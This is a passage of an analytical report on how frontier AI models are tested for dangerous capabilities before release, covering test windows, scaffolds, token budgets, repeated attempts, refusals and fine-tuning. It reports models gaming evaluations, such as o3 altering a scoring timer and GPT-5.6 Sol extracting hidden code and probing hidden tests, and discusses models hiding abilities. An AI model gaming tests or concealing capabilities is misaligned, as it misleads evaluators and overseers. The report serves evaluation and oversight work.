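These figures make it more likely that the near-final checkpoint's results understated what o1 could do. But the update was a third version, and OpenAI noted in a footnote that the card did not cover it. Some of the eight-point gain may already have been in the model released on 5 December, and some may have come from later training. SWE-bench Verified was also one of the autonomy tests, and a better score at fixing software does not show how much better the model had become at breaking into it.

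METR published a report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on 31 January 2025, but it had tested the earlier checkpoint of o1. METR's *Evaluation reports* list, which runs to November 2025, has no later entry for o1. The joint report from the two institutes also covers only the early version.

OpenAI could have answered the question with fairly little effort, because the hacking challenges run automatically. It had apparently done something similar for o1-preview, replacing the near-final checkpoint's results with the released checkpoint's. The current edition of the o1 card has no such update for o1 itself, and the Low cybersecurity rating still depends on the near-final checkpoint's scores of 13% and 13%.

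## What is lost when testing lasts days

Automated tests like OpenAI's hacking challenges are quick to repeat, but most of the work in a good capability test is slower. Somebody has to find out why the model failed, fix the cause and try again, and a short test window leaves little time for this.

### What testers do with the time

Two months before they tested o1, US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with much the same routine of practice runs, repairs and full tests. They still found a few bugs in the tasks when they reviewed the final results, and had to correct them.

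A trial run takes little more than the model and a working scaffold. Reading transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did, takes skilled people, because a reader who doesn't understand the task can't tell a bad idea from a good one with a mistyped command. Every repair takes a programmer and then a new run to check it. Expert probing, in which specialists question the model freely and follow up its answers, requires people who are scarce and have other jobs. For studies with human participants, testers have to recruit and train people and mark their work. To train the model further, testers need suitable examples, computing power and the developer's permission to change the model.

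Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can use public benchmarks and basic prompting, but usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests. Testers probably drop human studies and extra model training first, since these give no result until the end, and then stop fixing failed tests. They keep the automated run because without it they would have no score to report.

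Each omission affects the results differently. If testers skip the trial run, a broken tool stays broken throughout the test, and the model scores zero on every task that needs it. If nobody reads the transcripts, nobody learns that the tool was broken. Without reruns, testers may miss an ability that the model shows only occasionally. Without expert probing, they never give the extra hint that would have turned a half-right answer into a working plan. Without extra training, a skill that the model has but rarely uses can stay hidden. Without a human study, testers have to guess how much a novice would gain from the model, and they may guess too high or too low.

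A made-up example shows how much the length of a test can matter. Suppose a model scores 30% on its first run, which takes a day, and would score 50% with a perfect set-up. Each round of reading, repairing and rerunning takes four more working days and closes half of the remaining gap, so after *n* rounds the score is 50 − 20/2ⁿ. A team with three days reports 30%, a team with five days 40%, a team with ten days 45% and a team with twenty about 49%. If the developer's cut-off is 43%, the teams with three and five days would clear the model and the other two would not. The early rounds raise the score most, so going from five days to ten adds five points, while going from twenty to twenty-five adds about one.

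Extra time can also lower a score, because testers may find that some passes came from cheating. Charnock and colleagues expect longer access to reduce both missed and overstated abilities.

### Calendar time, staff time and access

Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so a longer window means more expert hours. In practice, a tester can have a model for a week and spend little of that time on any one kind of work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three experts with PhDs spent about 22 hours in total questioning them, or roughly one working day each. More experts could have asked more questions in the same week.

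Extra staff help less with work that has to happen in sequence. Ten people can read ten transcripts at once, but nobody can start the rerun until the repair is finished, and more staff don't make a long run finish sooner.

Developers also limit how many tokens a tester may use per minute. The simulated attack on a company that AISI ran with Claude Mythos Preview allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, so ten runs could use a billion. At a limit of, say, 200,000 tokens a minute, a billion tokens would take 5,000 minutes, or almost three and a half days. One test of one model would then take up about half of a one-week window, even if nothing needed fixing.

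Testers can work faster when developers give them good access to the model. Reasoning models work through a problem in text that developers usually hide from users, and a tester who can read it can more easily tell whether a model refused, gave up or lacked the skill. Developers can also share the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which lets testers estimate some success rates more accurately than by sampling answers. And a tester who knows which tool formats the model saw in training doesn't have to find them by trial and error.

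METR did not have the tool formats when it tested o1. By June 2026, its access was much better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a version OpenAI called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness.

### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The Financial Times report that set off the dispute over checkpoints in April 2025 cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess OpenAI's models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4 had had about six months. One person who was testing o3 at the time called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster" (TechBriefly, 2025). A person who knew the GPT-4 tests said that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing, according to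 Windows Central.

If that is right, a one-week test of GPT-4 would probably have missed them. If testers were equally likely to find such an ability on any given day and needed two months on average, they would have an 11% chance of finding it within a week, 37% within four weeks and 95% within six months. The odds for o3 were probably better, because testers in 2025 had tests ready to run and some idea of what to look for, while GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their tests. The two-month figure comes from one anonymous source.

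OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions of only older, weaker models, which automation does not explain.

The six-month figure is plausible. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes OpenAI as saying it began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. The list is the fullest public collection of such dates, but an AI model compiled it and miclchen only spot-checked it.

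Months of outside testing can hide how little time a company's own staff had to test a model. Outside experts probed snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch in May. Yet Windows Central cites a 2024 report that OpenAI's own safety team had little time to test the model, and that the company had sent launch party invitations before the team ran its tests.

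### METR's test of o3 and o4-mini

METR published its results on o3 and o4-mini days after the Financial Times report. OpenAI said the work took 15 days and METR said three weeks, but both may mean the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had tested the models "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, and that it expected more elicitation effort to raise the scores.

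METR reported a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, longer than for any other public model and longer than METR had projected from earlier trends. o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to speed up a graphics-chip program, it tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer. METR counted successful cheating as failure. It saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but said that its tests would not necessarily have caught this.

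According to OpenAI's summary, METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. OpenAI also denied compromising on safety, according to *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, All Global News' rewrite of a TechCrunch article. TechCrunch later added that METR had not meant that it had less time for o3 than for o1. METR's complaint was therefore about whether three weeks were enough, and this case does not show that OpenAI had cut its testing time.

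The short test probably did not lead to a false clearance for o3 on AI research. OpenAI had noted that real machine-learning projects take from a month to more than a year. Even if better scaffolds had tripled the time horizon METR measured for o3, it would have been about four and a half hours, far short of such projects.

### Test windows from 2024 to 2026

Outside testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The table lists tests for which the tester or developer described both the conditions and the limits of the result. In the most recent, METR (2026) ran five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 and called the evaluation preliminary.

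| Model and date | Tester | Test window | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Could not confidently say how capable the model might be at most |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" | Users would probably find ways to get more out of the model |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Expected higher scores with more elicitation |
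| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Could not say whether the safeguards would stop a determined user |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No length given | No robust measurement of the model's abilities |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | Did not aim to check any specific Anthropic threshold |

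Government testers had some of the shortest windows. UK AISI had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6, according to miclchen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly US AISI, had a week for each of the two Opus models. For Opus 4.5, that week included at least two or three days of red teaming.

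The known testing periods have not shortened steadily. METR had seven days with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, three weeks with GPT-5 that summer and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. These cases may not be typical, because developers and testers often don't publish the length of a test. Testers can also have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before launch and used three of those weeks for testing.

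The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is the most worrying in the table, although METR's access was unusually good. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. It extracted hidden source code in one task, and in another it used a trial submission to learn about the hidden tests. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

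Two hundred and seventy hours is almost seven 40-hour weeks, as long as some real research projects. METR did not trust any of the three figures, and a well-defined software task is easier than research of the same length. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. For o3, the measurement alone had left a comfortable margin.

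METR also had one much longer assignment, working with Anthropic for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. It changed its view several times on what might slow further progress, and at the end it still had little confidence in its answer. A team that had stopped after ten days would have reported one of the earlier views. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

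### What automation can and cannot speed up

Heidecke's argument works well for tests made of fixed questions. In its eight days with GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran a 322-question virology test on the newer checkpoint at least ten times. The checkpoint scored 52.0%, with an uncertainty of only 0.3 points, and beat every human expert who had taken the test.

SecureBio learned much less from its longer tasks. In one set, the model had to plan and carry out steps of a protein-design project with specialised biology software. It refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining runs. In another set, the model reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes such as wrong indentation in a Python script. A program can count such failures in minutes, but somebody still has to find the cause and decide whether a user would have fixed it.

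AI models may eventually take over more of this work, but METR's evidence from November 2026 is discouraging. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a first-hand account of these tests, adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR tested public models, and developers may have better ones in-house. Still, the models it tested were weak at the skills testers most need, which are judging open-ended work and inventing good tests.

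Testers can do some of the slow work before the model arrives, such as writing questions, building practice networks, timing people on the same tasks and signing up experts. A well-prepared team can learn more in ten days than an unprepared one in thirty. But preparation only helps with problems that testers foresaw. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It decided that it would need new experiments that would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

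Other work has to wait for the model. Participants in a study need access to it, and a study of whether a novice can complete a laboratory procedure must also allow time for cells to grow, however close the launch date is. Experts probing the model base each question on its previous answer. Extra training has to start from a trained model, and testers then have to test the result.

Longer windows also have drawbacks, according to Charnock and colleagues. The developer has to assign staff to supervise the testers and may have to delay the release. If it keeps training the model instead, the released version will again differ from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that this can happen even within 20 working days, the period that the EU's code of practice recommends for most evaluations.

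## Prompts, tools and budgets that draw out too little

Testers who have the final version of a model and plenty of time can still score it too low if they set up the test badly. Several small faults can lower a score as much as one large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic AI research, gives the example of a set-up with nine features, each of which reveals 95% of what the model can do. If the losses are independent, the test shows 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the model's ability. At 90% each, it shows 39%. Real losses are not independent, since a good tool can make up for a vague prompt, so the figures only illustrate how quickly small faults can compound.

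Improvements to a set-up can be large and cheap. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the known methods into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating data for further training. It compares them by how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Epoch AI's (2023) summary of the work put some of the gains at 5 to 20 times the training compute, for less than 1% of the cost. This means that people without the money to train a large model can still improve an existing one.

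### Prompts, examples, tools and memory

A prompt caps the model's score if it leaves out something the model needs, such as the answer format or the fact that the model may keep trying. It can raise the score by asking the model to plan or to split a long task into steps. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist that the British institute's own testers use, which tells them to try every prompting technique that might help.

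Worked examples are solved tasks that testers put in the prompt for the model to imitate. They help when a model has a skill but cannot tell what the testers want. METR (2024) had to give the base version of GPT-4 a demonstration of how an agent behaves. In *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to bring out the ability, which they knew was there, without the password. Worked examples helped, though less than extra training did. A poor example can also hold a model back. If it shows a problem solved in three steps, the model may stop there on a problem that needs thirty.

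Tools set a harder limit, because a model can't carry out an attack without a way to run commands. A faulty tool can lower results almost as much as a missing one. METR tried an open-source agent that performed very poorly until METR added its own code for handling very long output and commands that never finished. Regardless of the model's skill, long output can push the instructions out of its context, and a command that hangs can use up the whole run.

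Memory handling matters most on long tasks. When the record of a model's work outgrows its context window, the scaffold can end the run, drop the oldest text, or replace that text with a summary, which is called compaction. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's researchers had the scaffold write a summary once the record passed 130,000 tokens, about two-thirds of the smallest context window among the models they tested. If a summary omits a password that the model found at step 12, the model has to find it again at step 200. If the scaffold discards the model's hidden reasoning after each step, the model must also work out its plan again.

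### The same model in different scaffolds

To measure what a scaffold adds, testers have to change only the scaffold. AISI asks its testers to start from a suitable baseline, run a small pilot study, and keep answers to the test tasks out of the material they use to improve the set-up. It also asks them to report the changes that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

METR ran an early comparison of this kind in 2024 on 195 tasks that it had not used to develop its agents, including programming puzzles, faulty servers to repair and hard science questions. It built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first could only run commands and Python code, and the second used OpenAI's own format for tool calls. The third added browsing, file editing and image tools. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings,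 chose one.

With the simplest scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks before post-training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR's work on the scaffold then raised it only to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model's performance dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

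Some details weaken the reassurance. METR also ran two open-source agents, AutoGPT and the one whose tools it had to repair, and both did noticeably worse than its simplest scaffold with the same model. Testers could therefore easily lose performance by accident, even if they could not easily add much. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, which METR thought might have more room for easy improvement because OpenAI had probably done less to train them. METR had limited access for extra training and left many obvious techniques untried. At least one flaw had the opposite effect. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% was probably too low.

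Later comparisons found larger differences, as METR itself did when it adapted its scaffold for o1. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) cites a study of one model in many publicly ranked harnesses, where scores on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Because that range includes bad harnesses, it shows how far a careless choice can mislead, but it is weaker evidence of how much an expert could improve a decent set-up.

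In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs puzzle benchmarks, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. The Provider Adapter runs cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard runs.

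Although the puzzles do not test any dangerous ability, they are useful here because the score moved by 37 points while the model and the tasks stayed the same. How the harness handled memory mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the adapter as letting the model reuse prior work, which would explain the saving.

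OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of turning on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI tested its own model, but ARC Prize's later result for Astra makes the finding easier to believe.

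The two harnesses also caused confusion in the press. A widely shared comparison, which TNW itself had published, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a huge improvement but a smaller one. A developer could make the same mistake with a danger test if it tested its new model in a generic harness while customers used the model with the company's own memory features. The score would then be for a weaker system than the one customers had. With a cut-off of 80% and a gap like Astra's, the developer would clear a model that customers could push to nearly 100%.

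### Repeated attempts

The other settings determine how often and how long a model may try. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that every attempt fails. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will solve it at least once in 10 tries with a probability of 40%, and in 50 tries with a probability of 92%. So a tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures, on a task that an attacker with fifty attempts would very probably complete.

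The formula needs the success rate on each task, and an average over many tasks can mislead. Suppose a model averages 5% on a set of 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task, fifty tries per task will solve about 92 of them. If it always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, fifty tries per task will still solve only five. Testers can tell these cases apart only by repeating each task several times and publishing the results task by task.

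The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, is a fair model of an attacker who can check for success and loses little by failing. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can run a model hundreds of times, and a working attack will be obvious. The formula fits badly when the attacker can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A novice with fifty plans for a biological weapon, one of which would work, can't find the right one without laboratory skills and months of work. If the novice picks a plan at random, the chance of success is still *p*. The realistic figure usually lies between *p* and 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, depending on how well the attacker can check.

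A failed attempt can also end the attack. If each failure on a live network has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is *p* / (*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)), even with unlimited attempts. For *p* = 5%, that is about 21%, far below the 92% that the simple formula gives for fifty tries.

Testers can also have a program choose among several of the model's answers. Even a perfect chooser only reaches the "at least once" rate, because it can't pick a better answer than the model produced. A poor one may do no better than chance. METR's fourth scaffold used a chooser at every step, which roughly doubled the tokens per step.

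In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's researchers measured how much it helps a model to learn whether its answers are correct. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 999 chances to submit an answer within a single run. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether the answer was correct. In the other half, it learned only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it.

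Even the 9.3 points overstate how well a model would do for a user with no answer key, because the researchers gave credit if any submission in the run was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that a language model asked to pick the best answer can recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. The scoring rule for a danger test should therefore depend on the threat. Counting the best of many submissions suits a hacking task, where the attacker can see what worked, but most biology questions should be scored on a single chosen answer.

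### Token budgets

On hacking tasks, recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. AISI and the security company Irregular tested larger budgets in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. In 2024, testers had reason to think that a modest budget was enough, because the scores of METR's agents had levelled off by its limit of 500,000 tokens per task. METR meant that limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use.

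AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each, so a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would report about 17.5%. With a cut-off of 20%, a developer would clear the model at 10 million tokens but not at 50 million. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, so testers often have to stop while the score is still rising.

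Cost is a weaker reason for small budgets than one might conclude from these numbers. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with the 50-million limit and never more than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of seventy tasks would cost about $7,000. But the tester has to spread that sum over all seventy tasks, while an attacker with one target could spend it on 700 attempts.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is very high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. An economical attacker would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest. A government or a wealthy criminal group might spend far more, so a developer that stops testing at that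 budget may underestimate what the model can do.

Tight token budgets distort results most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 AISI hacking tasks and 211 METR software tasks, and compared its token use with the time a skilled person needs. Tasks that take a person a minute use thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks use millions, and week-long tasks use billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the closest to what a threshold describes. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

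Running more attempts helps only if a single attempt is long enough to succeed. Twenty attempts of 2.5 million tokens use the same total as one attempt of 50 million. But if a task takes 30 million tokens from start to finish, each short attempt has zero chance of success, so the chance of at least one success under the repeated-attempts formula is also zero for all twenty.

AISI also estimated how the token budget changes a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If a developer keeps the same limit from one generation to the next, its tests will probably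 understate each new model's abilities by more than they did the last model's.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold for its published trend line so that it can compare older and newer models. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the token limit, and all six on every attempt without it. Removing the limit pushes success rates so high that AISI can no longer calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for tracking progress, but a developer could not use a score from such a test to show that a model is below a danger threshold.

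Large budgets do not help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The gains below are in percentage points, or in the benchmark's own points for HealthBench's larger budget, and are averages across the six models:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
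|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

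The two software benchmarks gained little partly because testers already run them with large budgets. HealthBench scores, by contrast, were flat from a small budget onwards. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where feedback is weak. If so, budgets matter more for tests of hacking and AI research than for written questions about biology.

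AISI's researchers also reused data from 71 hacking challenges. All ten models they had tested on these were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even AISI's largest budget gave only a lower bound on what the models could do. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, and they warn that when a score stops rising, this may reflect the limits of the scaffold as well as the model.

### Whether heavy elicitation measures the model or the scaffold

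A developer could object that a score from an elaborate scaffold reflects the engineers' work more than the model's ability. For example, Riegler and colleagues put a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, inside a pipeline for finding security flaws that included search rules and test material written by people. The pipeline found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a program. Without the human-written parts, the same model found none of the nine when a flaw had to be confirmed by a crash, and two when it only had to point to the right line of code.

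But anyone who wants to misuse a model can also download a scaffold or write one. If a tool that attackers can easily get turns a harmless model into a dangerous one, a test that leaves it out will miss the danger. Riegler and colleagues themselves conclude that offensive ability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together.

The reply works better for some scaffolds than others. Astra's adapter preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations, so the ideas that solved the puzzles presumably came from the model. In the flaw-finding pipeline, people had supplied much of the relevant knowledge in advance. Testers can separate the two cases by putting an older or weaker model into the same scaffold. If the old model fails and the new one succeeds, the new model made the difference, even if it needed the scaffold. If the old model scores just as well, the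 new one has added nothing that the test can detect. The small model already found all nine flaws, so the flaw-finding pipeline could not show whether a stronger model was more dangerous.

AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different technical skills, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A test with a simple prompt and a small budget estimates what a casual user can do. One with a good scaffold and a large budget estimates what a skilled group can do. For a threshold about novices, a set-up that only a specialist could operate may exaggerate the risk, unless someone packages it for others to use. For a threshold about automated attacks on well-defended companies, the simple test would be unsuitable. A developer that reports both scores lets readers see how much the result depends on the attacker's skill.

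### How rarely published results describe the set-up

Readers can judge a low score only if they know how the testers obtained it, and most academic papers do not report this. In an audit released in May 2026 and revised that September, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large database of publications and found 18,574 papers, mostly from 2023 to early 2026, that had tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used a language model to extract the testing details from every abstract, and from the full text where they could get it (4,766 papers).

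Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% said in the abstract whether it was switched on, and 21.2% said so in the full text. Where each applied, the full texts mentioned prompting in 71.9% of cases but tool use in only 5.6%, even though tools can decide whether a model is able to attempt a task at all. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) described every setting that applied to their model, though the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

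These figures come from academic papers, and developers' system cards may describe their settings more fully. OpenAI's card for o1, for example, stated how many attempts and rounds of tool use it had allowed in the hacking challenges. A paper that does not describe its settings may still have used good ones, and Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that better elicitation would have reversed any paper's conclusion. They could read the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and half of those were about medicine. They used a language model to do the reading, and two people checked a sample.

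Still, they estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A policymaker who reads that AI fails at some task may be reading about an old model tested without tools and with its reasoning switched off. AISI wants testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because its budget was too small. It notes that some organisations now do this, but not consistently.

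## Refusals and missing fine-tuning

Good prompts, tools and budgets achieve little if the model refuses the task. They may also fail to bring out a skill that would appear after a small amount of extra training (fine-tuning). Testers have a standard remedy for refusals, but it does little to make up for missing fine-tuning.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions in a test and gets half of the rest right. It scores 20%, the same as a model that answered every question and got 80% wrong. If the first model had answered everything, it could have scored anywhere from 20% to 80%. Leaving out the refused questions gives 50%, but this is a fair estimate only if those questions were no harder than the others. Models mostly refuse the dangerous questions, which are the ones the test is about.

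Refusals can also make a newer model look weaker than an older one. When outside experts tried to get harmful answers from three of its models, OpenAI found that GPT-4o refused 34.2% of their requests, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%. The exercise tested safety, not ability. But if each model could have answered half of the requests correctly, and had refused those as often as the rest, they would have scored about 33%, 22% and 18%, with the differences due entirely to safety training.

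This happened in a 2025 test of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI was preparing to release as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its weights (the numbers that make it up), run it and train it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the model long-form questions about creating a biological threat. With its safety training in place, the model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score badly understated what it could be trained to do. After further training that removed the refusals and added some biology, it scored higher than human experts, whose baseline was about 20%.

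Most tests of dangerous capabilities use harmless substitute tasks, so models rarely refuse them. Of OpenAI's four main biology tests, gpt-oss often refused only the long-form questions, and it never refused a hacking exercise. But refusals are still a problem. GPT-5.5, for example, refused many of SecureBio's protein-design tasks.

### What a helpful-only version can and cannot fix

The usual solution is to test a helpful-only version. OpenAI made one of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues report that it refused almost no unsafe requests and answered hard science questions as well as before. Testers who can't get such a version may try jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering. OpenAI had to do this with other companies' open models. Jailbreaks don't always work, and any remaining refusals lower the score.

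A helpful-only version shows how a model performs when it doesn't refuse, but not how it could perform after more training. Suppose a model refuses hacking tasks and, once the refusals are removed, does them badly because its developer never trained it on that kind of work. An attacker who trains it on similar exercises might soon make it competent. Testers would have to do the same training to find out.

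Whether they need to do so depends on what access the attacker has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability itself, for example by including a French dictionary in a test of translating French words. Attackers who can only send prompts to a developer's service are limited to the capabilities the model possesses in this sense, but attackers who can train the model are not.

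Attackers can fine-tune a model after downloading open weights or stealing closed ones. They can also use a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a developer's model on their own examples. The developer can inspect those examples and close a suspicious account, but it has no such control over weights already on somebody else's computer. Fine-tuning also matters for thresholds about AI research, because the developer's own staff can train the model whenever they like.

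Fine-tuning is still a useful check on a model that outsiders can only prompt, because it may reveal an ability that some undiscovered prompt would also reveal. But it may also teach the model something new, in which case the test result will overstate what outsiders could do.

### OpenAI's commitment and Steven Adler's criticism

In its January 2025 system card for o3-mini, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to test the "worst known case" of each model before safety measures, using techniques that included custom post-training. But in April the Financial Times reported finding such tests only for older models. The Decoder added that the only fine-tuning result in the o3-mini card was for GPT-4o, which could solve a particular biological task after the extra training.

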